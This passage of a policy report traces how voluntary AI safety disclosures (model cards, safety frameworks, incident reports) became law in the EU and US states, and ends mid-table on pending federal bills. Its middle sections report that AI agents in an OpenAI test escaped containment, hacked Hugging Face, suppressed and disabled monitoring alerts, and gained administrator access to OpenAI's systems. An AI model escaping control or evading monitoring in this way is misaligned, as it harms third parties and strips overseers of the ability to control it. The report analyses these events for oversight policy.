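Carrots & Sticks, the policy database from which Krueger and colleagues took most of their mandates, is larger still, but the figures reported from it show what share of policies are mandatory, not how often voluntary ones become mandatory. In its third edition, 72% of 180 reporting policies were mandatory, up from 58% in 2006, according to G&Institute's *How Are Global Policies Driving the Future of Sustainability Reporting*. ResponseSource's *75% of global ESG policies lack bite in driving business change*, which covers a later edition, reports that 52% of policies were mandatory before 2015 and that the trend has since reversed. By 2024 the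 database held 2,677 policies from 132 countries, and voluntary measures were still gaining, according to GRI's *Sustainability disclosure still driven by voluntary policies*.

These percentages describe all the policies counted in each edition, and the editions cover very different numbers of countries. If governments issue enough new voluntary guidelines, the mandatory share falls even if every old guideline becomes law. The figures still count against the idea that disclosure moves steadily from voluntary to mandatory everywhere.

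### The range

A reasonable starting estimate is that a new voluntary scheme, with no recent disaster, has a 5% to 20% chance of becoming law within five years and a 15% to 40% chance within ten. The median lag is between 13 and 23 years. If stock-exchange rules count as mandatory, the five-year chance could be around 30%. In the two years after a disaster that the public notices, the chance of a new reporting duty is perhaps 25% to 50%, though this is the least reliable of these figures.

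## Which frontier AI disclosures does the law already require?

The EU and California already require frontier developers to disclose information about the risks of their most powerful models, and similar duties begin in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. Model reports and safety frameworks went from voluntary to compulsory faster than any of the 20 schemes used to calculate the base rates. The laws differ in who receives the information. California makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. The EU directly requires testing, but most of the results go to officials.

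### The voluntary timeline

Mitchell and colleagues circulated their model card proposal in October 2018 and presented it at a conference in January 2019. Developers adopted the researchers' suggestion voluntarily, one at a time. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 ran to dozens of pages and described tests by outside experts.

Incident reporting began separately. In November 2020 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that includes large technology companies, opened the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit an incident, and the editors rely mainly on news stories. Developers don't systematically use it to report on their own models, so it fits the definition of a voluntary disclosure regime poorly, but no earlier organised scheme fits better.

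On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House, and eight more joined that September. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test new systems before release, and to publish a report on each significant new model's capabilities, limits and suitable uses. This was the first organised scheme for model reports and for capability evaluations, so the time each took to become mandatory is measured from July 2023.

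Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. The companies at Seoul promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to halt work on a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. The time from voluntary to mandatory disclosure of frameworks is counted here from the Seoul summit. The British government had asked several companies for their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and counting from Bletchley would add about seven months.

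### The EU's duties

EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day companies made their promises in Seoul. The European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, so it was developed alongside the voluntary schemes rather than simply converting them into law.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model openly, including its weights, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

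The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them and to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. These duties apply to models on the EU market, so it is unclear how far they cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

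The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills in the details. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety and security chapter as independent experts. A provider can refuse to sign, but must then show the Commission another adequate way of complying. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signing creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume a signatory complies. The Act uses that phrase only for formal European standards, and lets providers "rely on" a code until such a standard exists. The difference would matter if the Commission challenged a signatory.

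Signatories must write a safety framework and, before placing each model on the market, send the AI Office a report on its characteristics, risks and safeguards, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The code also turns "undue delay" into deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting a serious incident, depending on severity. Signatories must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains. The public may see very little of this, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

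The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order safeguards, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

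The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). It postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models.

### How California's second bill succeeded

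Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, exactly one year before he signed its successor, SB 53. In his veto statement, he called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and a group of experts then wrote the California report on frontier AI policy. He had also objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although SB 53 has much the same focus.

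Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what Senator Scott Wiener's second bill left out. SB 1047 would have made developers:

- build in a way to shut a model down completely;
- put safety protocols in place before training began;
- hire an independent auditor every year;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but SB 53 caps them at $1 million.

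Most of what remained was already common practice. The framework must cover ten topics, such as capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the decision to release a model. Many of these topics appear in the voluntary frameworks that METR compared. The California Legislature let each large developer choose its own danger thresholds and tests.

A developer can also change its framework, and so legally weaken a promise, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument against writing test procedures into a statute. But compulsory transparency lets companies set the minimum standard, and a developer with a cautious, specific framework takes on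 more legal risk than one with a vague framework.

The release report also follows existing practice, since a developer can comply by putting the required information in its usual model card or system card. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would threaten security, but must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

### New York and Illinois copy the template

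New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had a law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version passed in June would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations.

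The changes brought the Act close to SB 53. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats, almost word for word, California's finding that developers already published frameworks voluntarily. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives some New York thresholds that no longer apply.

New York kept a few stricter terms. A large developer there must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic in its framework, while California requires it to describe only how it approaches each one. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also add reporting requirements by regulation. An early draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update the law's main definitions, but the final version leaves that to the legislature.

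Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), or on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the bill and, on the day the Illinois House passed it unanimously, released a voluntary governance framework designed to match all three state laws. Earlier voluntary documents had shaped the first of those laws.

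All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Who | To whom | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Public | Jan 2026 | Jan 2027 | Jan 2028 |
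| Release report: uses, limits and basic facts | All frontier developers | Public | Jan 2026 | Jan 2027 | Jan 2027 |
| Release report: risk assessments and results | Large developers | Public | Jan 2026 | Jan 2027 | Jan 2027 |
| Risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large developers | State, in confidence | Jan 2026 | Jan 2027 | Jan 2027 |
| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | State, in confidence | Jan 2026, within 15 days | Jan 2027, within 72 hours | Jan 2027, within 72 hours |
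| Statement of ownership and contacts | Large developers | State | none | Jan 2027 | Jan 2027 |
| Annual outside audit | Large developers | Public and state, with redactions | none | none | Jan 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the ownership statement and whistleblower protections as starting in 2027, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives a later date only for the framework and the audit. Release reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports have no separate date, so those requirements start with the Act on 1 January 2027. A large developer's release report must then summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois will not require for another year, though in practice the developer will already have one for California.

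The three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

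The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. If thieves steal a model's weights, the developer has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. The EU's code counts the theft alone as a serious incident, with a five-day deadline for reporting it. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

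These Acts require every frontier developer to publish the basic release report and report incidents, but the Acts' penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers.

Because the definition depends on computing power, a developer that reaches the same capability with less of it can stay outside the laws. Crowell & Moring wrote in July 2026 that a handful of models exceeded the threshold, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to update the definitions.

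Crowell & Moring and Davis Wright Tremaine both regard the three laws as a de facto national standard, because almost any major developer has users in these states. That is true of published documents, which anyone in the country can read. But an incident report to California's emergency office, like a confidential data breach filing, need not reach officials in Texas, although California may pass it to the federal government.

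### South Korea, China, Japan and Britain

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the results to the science ministry. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The assessment focuses on banned content and personal data, so it overlaps only partly with a frontier safety evaluation. Since November 2025, network operators have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents. Chinese companies that publish frontier safety frameworks do so voluntarily.

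Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 calls for companies to cooperate with the government, but it has no penalties and does not require them to publish safety information. The UK's *Government response on cyber security for AI* repeated a promise to build on the Bletchley and Seoul commitments with binding requirements for the few companies developing the most powerful AI, but ministers had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

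The grid shows the strongest duty that each jurisdiction has adopted, including duties that start in 2027 and 2028. "Public" means that the law requires disclosure to the public, and "confidential" means that it requires disclosure only to officials.

| Practice | EU | California, New York, Illinois | South Korea | China | Japan and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card or release report | Confidential | Public | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
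| Safety framework | Voluntary, through the code | Public | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Results of risk evaluations | Confidential | Public, in summary | Confidential | Confidential, mainly on content | Voluntary |
| Risks from internal use | Unclear | Confidential | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Incident reports | Confidential | Confidential | Voluntary | Confidential, cybersecurity only | Voluntary |
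| Outside audit report | Voluntary | Public in Illinois only | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The grid leaves out training data, though the EU and California both require a public summary of it. California's requirement comes from a separate law that took effect on 1 January 2026.

### Who has to test, and who gets to look?

No jurisdiction in the grid clearly requires a developer to run specified tests, publish the full results and let an outsider check them. The EU comes closest on testing, because its evaluation duty applies whatever a developer has promised. South Korea's duty to assess risks is similar. In the three American states, a developer only has to run the tests in its own framework.

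American state laws do more than European law to make results public. Large developers must publish a summary of their results in those states, while a European who wants the same information may have to rely on what a developer publishes voluntarily or to comply with California law.

Outsiders have a legal right to examine the model itself only in the EU, where the AI Office can demand access. The code also requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory searched but found nobody qualified. California and New York require large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but a developer can lawfully report that none did.

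The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which includes following its own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model, so a developer that makes weak promises could pass the audit by keeping them. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

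### Measuring the lags

The table gives these lags to one decimal place because rounding to whole years would hide the differences. It dates the EU's law to June 2024 and New York's to the governor's first signature. Using the date of New York's final text instead would add about three months to its lag to enactment. The New York and Illinois duties have not begun, so their lags to duty are based on scheduled start dates.

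| Practice | Jurisdiction | Scheme began | Law adopted | Duty begins | Lag to enactment | Lag to duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model report, to officials | EU | July 2023 | June 2024 | Aug 2025 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Model report, public | California | July 2023 | Sept 2025 | Jan 2026 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model report, public | New York | July 2023 | Dec 2025 | Jan 2027 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Model report, public | Illinois | July 2023 | July 2026 | Jan 2027 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
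| Safety framework | California | May 2024 | Sept 2025 | Jan 2026 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Safety framework | New York | May 2024 | Dec 2025 | Jan 2027 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Safety framework | Illinois | May 2024 | July 2026 | Jan 2028 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Running evaluations | EU | July 2023 | June 2024 | Aug 2025 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Assessing risks | South Korea | July 2023 | Dec 2024 | Jan 2026 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Incident reports | EU | Nov 2020 | June 2024 | Aug 2025 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
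| Incident reports | California | Nov 2020 | Sept 2025 | Jan 2026 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Incident reports | New York | Nov 2020 | Dec 2025 | Jan 2027 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Incident reports | Illinois | Nov 2020 | July 2026 | Jan 2027 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Outside audit | Illinois | July 2023 | July 2026 | Jan 2028 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

China has no row because its registration duty did not follow an organised voluntary scheme.

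The fastest of the 20 historical schemes, Britain's climate-risk rule for premium-listed companies, took about three and a half years to become law. Every lag in the table for model reports and safety frameworks is shorter. The lags for incident reporting are longer, but they are the least reliable in the table because they are measured from a database of third-party reports.

Starting the count for model cards at the January 2019 conference would add four and a half years to each of those lags, making California's 6.7 years instead of 2.2. That would still be short by historical standards, but not exceptionally so.

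There is also less evidence here than fourteen rows suggest. The rows come from five laws, and the three American ones share a template, so the table contains perhaps three fairly independent decisions to legislate. The EU was already working on its law before either the White House or the Seoul commitments existed, so its lag of 0.9 years reflects voluntary commitments and legislation overlapping more than commitments becoming law.

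A table of laws also leaves out places that have not passed one. Developers' commitments to Britain, Japan and the US federal government remain non-binding, so these are censored cases, meaning that disclosure had not become mandatory by the end of the period measured. By early December 2026, their voluntary regimes had lasted about 3.4 years for model reports and 2.5 years for safety frameworks.

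## Have the first AI disclosure laws produced the reports they promised?

The first AI disclosure laws have produced only some of the reports they promised. Under California's SB 53, developers have published promises that outsiders can check, and EU regulators have begun asking developers formal questions. But according to California's emergency office, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the year's best-known AI incident. No penalty under either law had become public by early December 2026.

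### What companies disclosed when they had a choice

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies (Apple had joined the original 15 in 2024) on their eight commitments. It used a marking scheme for each commitment and counted only evidence that companies had made public. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security but no published account of it would also have scored zero, so the results are better evidence about disclosure than about security.

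The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as where their training data came from. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

Both the rise and the fall partly reflect changes in how the scores were compiled. In 2024 the researchers asked developers directly for information, and some disclosed things they had never published. The 2025 edition added questions and companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Still, the scores show no sign of voluntary disclosure steadily improving on its own.

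The 2025 scores came out a few weeks before companies' duties under California's SB 53 began, so they make a reasonable baseline. But much of what the index covers, such as training data and how people use a model, has little to do with SB 53, so companies could comply fully without changing their scores much.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) left the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November.

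KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In such a case, a duty to report incidents can't help much until somebody else notices the problem. Reporting of drug side effects has the same limit, because a doctor who doesn't suspect the drug won't file a report.

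OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

| Who learned of the incident | How | Did a law require it? |
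|---|---|---|
| The public | OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, then longer reports by OpenAI and outside investigators | No |
| EU AI Office | Notice from OpenAI | Yes, on the reading of two legal scholars |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Public information; no SB 53 report was due | No, according to the office |
| California's attorney general | OpenAI's answers to subpoenas, which the attorney general considers inadequate | Yes, by subpoena |

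Most of what Californians know about the incident therefore came from voluntary disclosure, seven months after the state's mandatory scheme had begun.

### Why SB 53 did not cover it

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The agents did get out of control, but the public accounts of the break-in describe no deaths or injuries, and nothing on the scale of the Act's catastrophic risks.

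In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone's account of the state's lawsuit. This seems closer than the Hugging Face attack to the statute's category for models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, though someone would still have to show that the agents' behavior meant a materially higher catastrophic risk.

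SB 53's other duties were no better suited to the case. No release report was due, because these agents ran on experimental versions. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes confidential summaries of internal risks, which might eventually mention an escape, but the public would not see them. California's data breach law could require a victim whose data was stolen to notify its customers, but it would not require the developer whose agents broke in to do so.

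### Why the EU's rules probably did

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident, but that future incidents may not be reportable.

The EU's rules can require a report even when no one is injured, but future escapes could still go unreported. The rules may not cover a model that the developer only uses or tests internally. They also count only harm that has already happened, so officials might never learn of an escape that a developer catches before it causes harm.

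OpenAI sent its notice to officials, so people in Europe who wanted to know what happened in July had to read the same voluntary announcement as everyone else.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. The company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define these as cases where a model's conduct could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

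This definition fits the Hugging Face attack closely, but it may be too narrow. The attorney general's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also compromised OpenAI's internal systems and gained administrator-level access to some of them. The proposed definition would exclude an incident like that because it has no outside victim, even though a model that can take over its developer's systems is at least as worrying as one that can attack another company.

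Like the food companies that came to support wider nutrition labelling, OpenAI already has to comply with the existing law. A wider law would require its competitors to disclose incidents, as OpenAI had just done voluntarily. OpenAI's interest in that outcome doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

The request came ten days before the California legislature's deadline for passing most bills that year. In September Governor Newsom instead issued an executive order that told state agencies to develop new AI safety plans and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Such an order can direct state agencies, but it cannot change a statute's definition of an incident.

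### Has OpenAI followed its own framework?

Watchdog groups have started to check whether large developers follow their SB 53 frameworks. In February 2026, one group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

A more detailed accusation came in September from the Midas Project, a non-profit organisation that monitors AI companies. It alleged at least three violations during the year. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, explain the dispute. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, says that the company will assess each new model in four categories and give it a risk tier from one to three in each:

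- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave a tier in any category.

OpenAI did publish risk evaluations, but under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it used to rate Astra "critical" for cyber capability, the highest level. It told the reporters that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices match legal requirements. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control, the risk that became real in July.

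Before SB 53 took effect in 2026, OpenAI would have risked only embarrassment. Now the attorney general could seek a penalty, although the maximum of $1 million per violation is small for a company of its size. A vaguer framework would have been safer for OpenAI, since nobody could have accused it of leaving out tiers it hadn't promised.

### The state sues under other laws

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but the complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate oversight. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he calls risky. An unfair competition claim in California can rest on breaches of other statutes, so the case could still involve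 SB 53.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the incident.

Much of California's complaint alleges that OpenAI withheld information. According to the state, the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. Pennsylvania also joined a coalition of 15 that demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

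According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the complaint is accurate, that figure emerged through an investigation. The routine reporting rules did not require OpenAI to disclose it, since a loss of control that injures nobody is usually not reportable. General laws can punish concealment, as they did when the former Yahoo was penalized for hiding a breach, but only slowly and after somebody has become suspicious.

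California has not yet published an official count of incidents. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of required reports. The statute requires the report to contain anonymised and aggregated information, according to the text on CounselStack. The report could record very few incidents, or none, which would be hard to interpret because either a safe industry or a narrow definition of an incident would produce a low count.

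### The AI Office starts asking

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to evaluate models and report incidents. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then, and takes the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

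According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

These questions are better than those on a standard incident form, but the Commission needed to ask them after the companies had already made headlines. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the earlier notices left out some of what officials wanted to know. The answers are not public, so outsiders can't check whether the new powers have improved what officials learn.

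Uuk also describes an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The letter urges the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, to impose fines or remove models from the market. It points out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs its own way to check claims about computing power and test results.

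### Too narrow, or a sound start?

Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, thinks the state made a mistake when it replaced SB 1047 with a narrower law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened the narrower law, SB 53, after lobbying by the technology industry. On this view, the law's failure to cover the hacks was foreseeable. A law that requires reports only after deaths or a billion dollars of damage will miss the smaller failures that could warn of a larger one. Aviation regulators have collected reports of near misses for 50 years for that reason.

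*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, takes the other view and calls California's SB 53 a "critical first step". It argues that governments that act too early may entrench bad rules, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. In its account, SB 53 addresses both risks by first making companies produce evidence that later rules can use. Officials then have to verify what the companies tell them.

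That argument depends heavily on how the state implements the law. The Carnegie study lists several choices that still matter, including which companies the rules cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials sort incoming incident information. It says California must strengthen the organisations that can evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the study's contributors have a stake in how the law is implemented. One writer now works at Anthropic, another at the Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

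The evidence so far supports Wiener on incident reports and Carnegie on frameworks. SB 53 did not require a report of the kind of event a government would want to hear about, and a law meant to gather evidence cannot do so if its main reporting requirement has such a high threshold. But SB 53's framework rule has already given critics a specific promise to hold OpenAI to, and the White House commitments never gave them one that a court could enforce.

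The case for a modest first law also depends on later amendments, which can take decades. Congress took 44 years to extend side-effect reporting to the non-prescription drugs it had initially left out. New York may move faster, because its new AI office can add reporting requirements without another bill.

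## Could AI disclosure become binding under US federal law?

AI disclosure could become binding under federal law, but probably only with Republican votes. As of early December 2026, no federal law requires a frontier developer to publish a model report or a safety framework, or to report that it has lost control of a model. The federal government relies on voluntary agreements and some power to stop a release. Members of Congress are working on four serious proposals for a binding law. The Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, but President Trump can veto whatever they pass.

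### What binds companies now

Some general duties already apply to AI companies. A listed company must tell investors about a material cyber incident, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers. Neither duty requires a developer to test a model or publish the results.

The government came close to a reporting rule once before. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report large training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished a rule for regular reports. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the new administration aims to win the AI race, particularly against China, partly by removing rules it considers burdensome.

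In June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary agency reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement, as Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains.

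The reviews soon looked less voluntary. Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company supplies sensitive technology to foreigners. On 12 June the department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It got approval for a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

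Lawfare's article calls the result a licensing system in practice. A company that has seen the government force a rival's models off the market is unlikely to release its own if officials object, so a voluntary review works much like a permit. But a licensing system normally has published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release details of its framework. Companies therefore face some of the burden of licensing without the usual protections.

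Officials may learn a lot about a model from these reviews, but the reviews don't require anyone to inform the public. No rule sets out which companies must take part or what they must hand over. This report therefore doesn't count the arrangement as a conversion from voluntary to mandatory disclosure.

### The September accord

On 29 September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. It contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed the first deadlines on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

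| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, appoint an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Hugging Face experienced this kind of unexpected access in July.

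A company that misses one of these dates breaks a promise but not the law, and the accord sets no fine. Stan points out that the accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. None of the five commitments is to publish the auditors' findings. The last commitment is weaker still because it is only to aim to hold a board meeting, so a company that tries and fails has arguably kept it.

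Missing a deadline could still have indirect consequences. A company that claimed to have an auditor when it had none could face a deception case. Officials could also treat its next model less favorably, and after June that threat is credible. But they wouldn't have to, and a company that said nothing about a missed date might face no consequences.

The audits could matter most in the long run. The accord should put auditors in place a year before Illinois starts requiring annual outside audits in January 2028. If their work goes well, Congress will have a tested procedure to copy, which may shorten the time between passing a law and its duties taking effect.

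### Four proposals in Congress

The current proposals grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state AI laws, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the bill.

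On 23 July, Obernolte and Franklin introduced the frontier-model part of a broader proposal as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

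Four stronger proposals followed in the autumn. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The fourth is a Senate draft, and Stan (2026) summarises its reported terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

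| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
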